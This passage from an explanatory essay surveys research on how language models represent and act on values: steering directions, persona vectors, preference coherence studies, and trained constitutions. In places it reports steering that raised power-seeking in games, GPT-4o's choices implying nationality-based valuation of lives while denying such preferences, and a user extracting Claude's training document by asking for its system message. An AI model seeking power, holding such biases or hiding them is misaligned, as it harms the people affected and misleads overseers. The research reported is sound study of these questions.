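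The shortcuts in Abdulsalam and colleagues' experiment are a small example of this. The step from "bae" to "a" follows from two rules the model had learned, so in a sense it contains no new information, but the model still had to find it. The boy's geometry raises the same difficulty, because the theorem about the diagonal follows from simpler truths about squares. Even if Socrates' questions had carried none of the answer, the boy might have worked it out on the spot rather than known it beforehand.

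A record of the learning can help separate these possibilities. Abdulsalam and colleagues saved their model at many points in training, so they could see when each shortcut first appeared and whether the model used it again. The *Meno* records only one short lesson, and Socrates draws the diagonal himself.

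## How language models hold values with and without a prompt

When someone asks a language model whether to take a better-paid job far from home, its advice will give some weight to money and some to family, even if nobody has told it how to balance them. A company can also put an instruction in the prompt, such as to answer as a person who values tradition. The instruction names the value and may define it, but it can't contain advice about every job, marriage and inheritance that users will ask about. Most of the content of the traditional-sounding answers must therefore come from the model's trained weights. The instruction might draw on whatever already gives the model its leanings, or on something the model uses only when it is playing a role.

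### Two directions for each value

The psychologist Shalom Schwartz lists ten basic human values: Achievement, Benevolence, Conformity, Hedonism, Power, Security, Self-Direction, Stimulation, Tradition and Universalism. He arranges them in a circle, with compatible values such as Benevolence and Universalism close together and conflicting ones such as Benevolence and Achievement on opposite sides.

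Han, Lim and colleagues (2026), in *Dual Mechanisms of Value Expression*, looked for these values inside several models. They collected 26,334 questions that people had put to chatbots. A model answered them without any instruction about values, and again with an instruction to prioritise one of the ten, which the researchers worded in hundreds of ways. GPT-4o-mini then sorted the answers into those that expressed the value and those that didn't, and agreed with human judges 91.5% of the time. For each answer, the researchers averaged the activations in a layer over all the answer's tokens. They then computed a direction for the value:

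v = (average over answers that express the value) − (average over answers that do not).

Each value has two directions at each layer, one from the uninstructed answers (called intrinsic) and one from the instructed answers (called prompted).

The cosine of the angle between two directions measures how much they overlap. It is 1 if they point the same way and 0 if they are at right angles. To find what is left of a direction v without another direction w, the researchers subtracted the part of v that lies along w, called its projection:

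v_rest = v − ((v · w)/(w · w)) w.

If v has a length of 1 and the cosine is 0.6, the projection has a length of 0.6, and by Pythagoras' theorem the rest has a length of √(1 − 0.6²) = 0.8. Two directions can thus overlap a good deal while each keeps most of its length after the overlap is removed. The real overlaps were larger. Removing them shortened the prompted directions by 32% to 73%, compared with 20% in this example.

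The researchers also split each pair of directions into a shared part and a contrast. If the two directions have the same length, the shared axis runs halfway between them and the contrast axis is at right angles to it. With a cosine of 0.6, each direction has a component of about 0.89 of its length along the shared axis and about 0.45 along the contrast axis, where the two directions point opposite ways. The researchers sorted neurons by the axis they contributed to and found more aligned with the shared axis than with either end of the contrast axis.

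The researchers tested the directions by steering a model with each one while it filled in a questionnaire by Schwartz, which asks how well various descriptions fit the person answering. All the directions came from English answers, but the table gives the average change for Qwen2.5-7B over the ten values and five languages.

| Direction added | Questionnaire, six-point scale | Free answers, scored from 0 to 10 |
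|---|---|---|
| Unprompted | +1.74 | +0.98 |
| Prompted | +2.21 | +1.04 |
| Unprompted, overlap removed | +0.47 | +0.48 |
| Prompted, overlap removed | +1.62 | +0.52 |

On the questionnaire, the prompted direction kept about 73% of its effect after the researchers removed the overlap between the two directions, while the unprompted direction kept only 27%. This suggests that prompting adds something beyond what the two directions share. But in free answers both directions kept about half of their effect, so the difference may come largely from how models fill in questionnaires. Results also varied between models. In the smallest, with 1.5 billion weights, steering mostly lowered questionnaire scores in languages other than English.

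The unprompted directions produced more varied answers than the prompted ones. When steered towards Achievement, the model often used the words "work" and "project" with the unprompted direction, and "achievement" and "goals" with the prompted one. After the overlap between the two kinds of direction was removed, distinct two-word sequences made up 40% of all two-word sequences for the unprompted directions and 20% for the prompted ones. Even without steering, the model's answers were more varied when it had no instruction, so the difference probably came from the answers used to derive the directions. The part unique to the prompted directions also made models more likely to follow instructions in general, including ones unrelated to values.

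### What "intrinsic" means here

In this study, "intrinsic" means only that the prompt contained no instruction about values, not that the values are innate. The users' questions were still cues. In the researchers' example, the answer that expresses Achievement is a reply to "How can I increase my salary?", and the answer that doesn't is a reply to "How do I stop measuring my self worth by being productive?" Almost any helpful answer to the first question would sound more ambitious than almost any helpful answer to the second, whatever the model's own leanings. The unprompted direction may therefore partly reflect what users were asking for.

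Subtracting one average from another also always yields some direction. If researchers divided the answers by whether they contained an odd or even number of words, the two averages would still differ a little. The evidence that the directions are meaningful therefore comes from the effects of steering with them. Steering raised the intended values in several languages and changed the model's behaviour in a set of text-based games that offer chances to behave badly. Steering towards Power increased a measure of power-seeking by 11.3% with the prompted direction and 6.6% with the unprompted one, while steering towards Benevolence reduced it by about 3% with either. An arbitrary direction would be unlikely to have all these effects.

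The shared axes also recovered much of Schwartz's circle. Two dimensions captured 72.5% of the variation among the ten axes, and the axes fell into groups that roughly matched the four broad families of values in his theory. The contrast axes did not form a circle, so the shared part probably reflects what the values mean. But a system that had only learned how people talk about values might produce the same circle. Having directions for both Power and Benevolence doesn't show which value the model favors.

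A language model's leanings show up in how it answers before any steering. Across several models, steering raised a value's score less when its initial score was higher, with correlations of −0.66 for the unprompted directions and −0.74 for the prompted ones. Han and colleagues attribute this partly to a ceiling, because a model that already sounds benevolent has little room to sound more so.

A direction is closer to what Locke called an inclination than to a truth, because it moves answers towards kindness without stating that anyone ought to be kind. It could still represent kindness if the rest of the network uses it that way. The steering results give some support to this, at least for the shared part.

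### Persona vectors

A persona vector is a direction in a model's activations that corresponds to a character trait. Runjin Chen and colleagues introduced the method for finding these vectors in 2025. According to the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), the method needs only a description of the trait in ordinary words. An automatic procedure uses the description to produce two contrasting groups of responses, then subtracts one group's average activations from the other's. Developers can then measure how far a model's activations lie along the vector, or subtract the vector to weaken the trait, which could help when fine-tuning has unintentionally changed a model's personality. Other researchers made a vector for each end of each "Big Five" personality dimension and combined them by simple arithmetic to control several traits at once.

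Persona vectors come from prompts that ask for a persona, so they should resemble prompted value directions more than unprompted ones. Han and colleagues tested this with vectors for altruism and forgiveness.

| Direction | Cosine with altruism | Cosine with forgiveness |
|---|---|---|
| Benevolence, prompted | 0.42 | 0.39 |
| Benevolence, unprompted | 0.31 | 0.37 |
| Power, prompted | 0.23 | 0.09 |
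| Power, unprompted | 0.03 | −0.21 |

Benevolence was closer than Power to both altruism and forgiveness, as expected. The prompted directions were also closer than the unprompted ones, though the difference was tiny for Benevolence and forgiveness. Surprisingly, even the prompted Power direction overlapped somewhat with altruism. Perhaps all directions made from instructions share something because the model is following instructions in each case. A developer who uses a persona vector to monitor a trait should therefore check that it also detects the trait when nobody has asked for it.

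### Whether a model's preferences fit together

A person's values also show in what the person chooses when two good things conflict. Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*, tested whether the choices of language models are consistent enough to count as a system of values. They drew up 500 outcomes, such as "You receive a kayak" and "Global poverty rates decline by 10%", and made 23 models choose between pairs of them. They then gave each outcome x an average value μ_x and a spread σ_x, and fitted these numbers to the choices:

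P(model chooses x over y) = Φ((μ_x − μ_y) / √(σ_x² + σ_y²)).

Φ turns any number into a probability, with Φ(0) = 50% and Φ(1) ≈ 84%. A list of 500 outcomes contains 124,750 possible pairs, but the formula has only 1,000 numbers to adjust. If it can predict choices it wasn't fitted to, the choices must be consistent with each other. It predicted such choices better for larger models. These models also rarely had circular preferences, such as preferring x to y, y to z and z to x. Random choices would be circular in a quarter of all triples, since two of the eight possible patterns are circular, but the largest models' choices were circular less than 1% of the time.

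Probes could estimate the fitted values from a model's activations, more accurately in larger models. When asked open questions, such as which painting to save from a fire, the largest models named the option they ranked highest more than 60% of the time.

Some of the preferences were disturbing. From GPT-4o's choices between numbers of lives, the researchers calculated that it would trade about ten American lives for one Japanese life. The calculation assumes that the value of saving N people from a country is

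U(N) = a ln N + b,

where a and b depend on the country. In an invented case where a is 1 for both countries and b is 2.3 higher for Japan, one Japanese life has the same value as e^2.3 ≈ 10 American lives. Mazeika and colleagues note that the same model may deny any such preference if someone asks it directly.

In *Randomness, Not Representation*, Khan, Casper and Hadfield-Menell (2025) repeated the comparison between countries with GPT-4o. The model again ranked some countries above others when all four possible answers favoured one country or the other, but when they added a neutral answer, it chose that answer in every comparison. They also gave five models questions from an international opinion survey and changed only the order of the possible answers, or whether the model had to reply with a number or in words. These changes often moved the answers by more than the standard deviation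 between the average views of people in different countries, which is 0.114 on a scale from 0 to 1. They concluded that models largely construct such preferences in response to the way researchers ask.

The neutral answers don't entirely discredit the ranking. An employer might say in a survey that nationality makes no difference and still hire people of the same nationality whenever two candidates seem equal. Mazeika and colleagues had also allowed for indifference. Models with no clear preference often picked option A every time, or option B every time, whatever the options were. The researchers asked each question in both orders and averaged the results, so this habit produced an even split. If GPT-4o had been equally ready to pick any country, its choices should have come out even too.

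GPT-4o had two dispositions, one to rank the countries when it had to choose and one to treat them equally when it had a neutral option. Schwitzgebel might call this an in-between case, with no hidden fact about which answer is the model's real opinion. Anyone who plans to use the model needs to know which disposition will operate in the intended job, because some jobs, such as sorting emergency calls, may have no neutral option.

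### Wording, task and degree

Later experiments suggest that the effects of small changes in wording are not the strongest evidence against stable values. Mazeika and colleagues had already found similar rankings in seven languages, with typing errors, different labels for the options, and after long stretches of unrelated code. *Pseudo-Deliberation in Language Models* (2026) reports that rewording a prompt mainly changed how strongly models expressed a value, and seldom whether they were for or against it. In *Knowing But Not Doing* (2026), scores on a version of Schwartz's questionnaire varied by 9.3% of their average when the researchers reworded the prompt, while decisions in concrete situations varied by 2.5%. This difference is a reason to give the free answers in Han and colleagues' experiment more weight than the questionnaire scores.

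Changing the task had a larger effect. In *LLMs Contain Multitudes*, Trhlik, O'Flynn and colleagues (2026) had five models make similar choices while writing a news article, a Reddit post, a school essay or a video blog script, or with no task at all. The broad order of outcomes stayed the same, but the rates at which models traded one outcome for another changed by a factor of 2.47 at the median. The formula for the value of lives helps explain how both could happen. With *a* equal to 1, raising *b* by 0.9 multiplies the exchange rate by e^0.9 ≈ 2.5. A shift that small would hardly affect a choice between outcomes as far apart as a kayak and a fall in world poverty. We can therefore learn much less about GPT-4o from the figure of ten American lives for one Japanese life than from the broad order of its preferences.

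Among the five models, Claude Sonnet 4.6 changed its rankings of countries the most between tasks, and the smallest model, Llama 3.1 8B, changed them the least. Adapting to the task is part of writing well, so some of this variation may reflect skill rather than a lack of values. A speechwriter's drafts for two politicians would also imply different priorities, but the models were told only what kind of text to write, not to take on anyone's views.

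If a model prefers one outcome to another, it should still do so when the preferred outcome gets better. Ajayi, Chowdhury and Lazar (2026), in *Incoherent Values?*, tested this with 100 "ladders", each made of seven versions of an outcome from least to most desirable. They compared every version with 30 other statements, 20 times each. If p₁ is the share of comparisons that the least desirable version wins against a given statement, and p₇ the share that the most desirable version wins, a coherent model should satisfy

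p₁ ≤ p₂ ≤ … ≤ p₇.

On average, only 59.5% of these sequences kept the full order. But when the models directly compared two versions from the same ladder, they chose the better one 97.3% of the time. So a model might choose the better version in a direct comparison, but choose the worse version more often when each is compared with the same third statement.

Unlike Mazeika and colleagues, Ajayi and colleagues found no clear gain from model size. With reasoning switched off, GPT-5.4 Mini kept the order in 54.1% of sequences, compared with 41.3% for the larger, standard GPT-5.4. Letting the models reason before choosing raised these figures to 74.3% and 58.6%. Reasoning helped less with topics such as religion and personal freedom, on which people disagree and the training text presumably contains conflicting views.

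The test is strict in that a whole sequence fails if a better version wins just one fewer of its 20 comparisons than the version below it. It is lenient in that a model that always chose the ladder's statement, whichever version it saw, would pass, because its number of wins would never fall. The models did respond to the differences between versions, since a version's place on the ladder helped to predict choices the researchers had held back. Both sides' results may be right. Three items drawn at random from a list that includes kayaks and asteroid impacts will usually be far apart in value, so a fairly rough ranking is enough to avoid most circular preferences. Neighbouring steps on a ladder are much closer in value, so comparing them reveals the errors in a rough ranking.

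### Whether preferences motivate anything

Evans held that a belief must be available for many different projects. A preference that affected only a model's answers to questions about preferences would fail a similar test. In *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, Zhou and Ackerman (2026) first confirmed that seven models had consistent rankings of outcomes. Numbers fitted to some of the models' choices predicted 94.4% of the others. The researchers then asked each model to write essays, translations, grant proposals and reports on technical failures for a competition. They told the model that a sponsor would pay for a particular outcome if its entry won. That outcome was sometimes near the top of the model's ranking and sometimes near the bottom.

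Judges who did not know about the prizes compared the entries. Those written for a preferred outcome won 51.2% of the time, no better than chance. The models could have done better work, because entries written after a direct appeal for effort beat those written without one 76.8% of the time. Zhou and Ackerman conclude that consistent rankings are not evidence that a model's preferences motivate it.

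The result is fairly strong evidence about these tasks, but a model may have had no reason to think that the sponsor or the prize was real. People don't always write better for a cause they favour, either. Plainly harmful prizes did make the work worse, as entries written for a harmful cause won only 40.5% of the time against entries for a competition with no prize. The models had probably learned in post-training to avoid helping such causes, so here a trained aversion did affect essay quality.

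*Value Leakage* (2026) reports that when models worked on a task that would lead to a donation, how many times they tried did depend on who would receive the money. The two experiments may have had different results because a model can vary its persistence more easily than the quality of its prose. Together they suggest that some of a model's preferences affect some of its work, and that a ranking of those preferences isn't enough to show which.

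### Reciting a constitution and being governed by it

Developers also write down the values they want their models to have. In 2022 Yuntao Bai and colleagues at Anthropic published a method in which a model criticises and rewrites its own answers using a list of principles, which they called a constitution. The model is then trained on the rewritten answers. This training material need not include the principles themselves, so a model could learn to follow a principle without learning its wording, as children learn household rules by being corrected.

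Late in 2025, a user found that a model could also learn the wording of a document describing its values. Richard Weiss asked Claude Opus 4.5, which Anthropic had just released, for its system message, the instructions that come before a user's words. According to Weiss's account, quoted by the programmer Simon Willison, some answers included a section called "soul_overview", which described the model's values in detail. Models often make such things up, so Weiss generated the response ten times, and the only difference was one missing parenthesis. The section was not part of the system message. Amanda Askell, a philosopher at Anthropic, confirmed that the text was "based on a real document" used to train the model, Gizmodo reported. In January 2026 Anthropic published the full constitution, which is more than 35,000 tokens long, as Willison noted in *Claude's new constitution* (2026).

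A request for a system message contains almost nothing of what the constitution says, so it acted almost purely as a trigger, and the text must have come from the weights. The ten matching copies also support this, although a model set to pick only the likeliest tokens would repeat an invention just as exactly. Askell's confirmation rules out an invention. Few other cases show so clearly that a model has stored a set of principles in words.

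An inscribed principle is one that a system both stores and uses when it responds, and reciting the principle doesn't show that the system uses it. An official can know the anti-corruption code by heart and still take bribes. People may also follow rules they can't state, for example when they judge trolley cases. A model might recite its constitution because it trained on the document, but behave well because it trained on thousands of examples of good answers. In that case, the text it recites would play no part in its behaviour.

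Davies's test for a common cause suggests how to check whether the model's behaviour and its ability to recite its constitution have the same source. Researchers could train a copy of the model on an altered constitution, for example one that ranks convenience above privacy, without giving it any new examples of how to behave. If the copy recited the new ranking and also became careless with private information in many kinds of task, the recitation and the behaviour would have a common cause. If it recited the new ranking but was as careful as before, it would seem to have only memorised the text. Researchers could also make the model forget its constitution and see whether its behaviour changed.

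Published experiments come close to doing this. *Predicting Alignment Generalization with Value Representations* (2026) describes training models on one value from a constitution at a time and measuring the effect on their adherence to the others. This can show which values change together, but it trains the values directly and does not test the role of the written document. *Synthetic Persona Pretraining* (2026) compares models' priorities with those in a constitution. Two models that learned the desired character from the start of pretraining agreed with the constitution's priorities 75% and 65% of the time, while models trained in other ways agreed 28% to 32% of the time. However, the comparison covers only 16 values, and no single method's result differed significantly from chance.

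A company can instead put a constitution in the prompt. The model can then consult the text in a fairly literal sense, because attention can bring in information from its words each time the model produces a token. *Constitutional Value Potentials* (2026) examined models with eleven such clauses in their prompts. Before a model began its answer, probes on its activations could predict which of two values the answer would favour. They scored between 0.82 and 0.88 for three sizes of Qwen2.5, where 0.5 is chance. A classifier based only on counts of the words in the prompt scored about 0.70, so the activations contained information about the coming decision that the word counts did not reveal. But the probes mostly detected a broad contrast between being protective and being helpful or respecting the user's autonomy. They were less sensitive to differences among the protective values. A model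 may therefore have eleven separate clauses in its prompt but choose between them mostly on a much simpler basis, such as whether to help or hold back.
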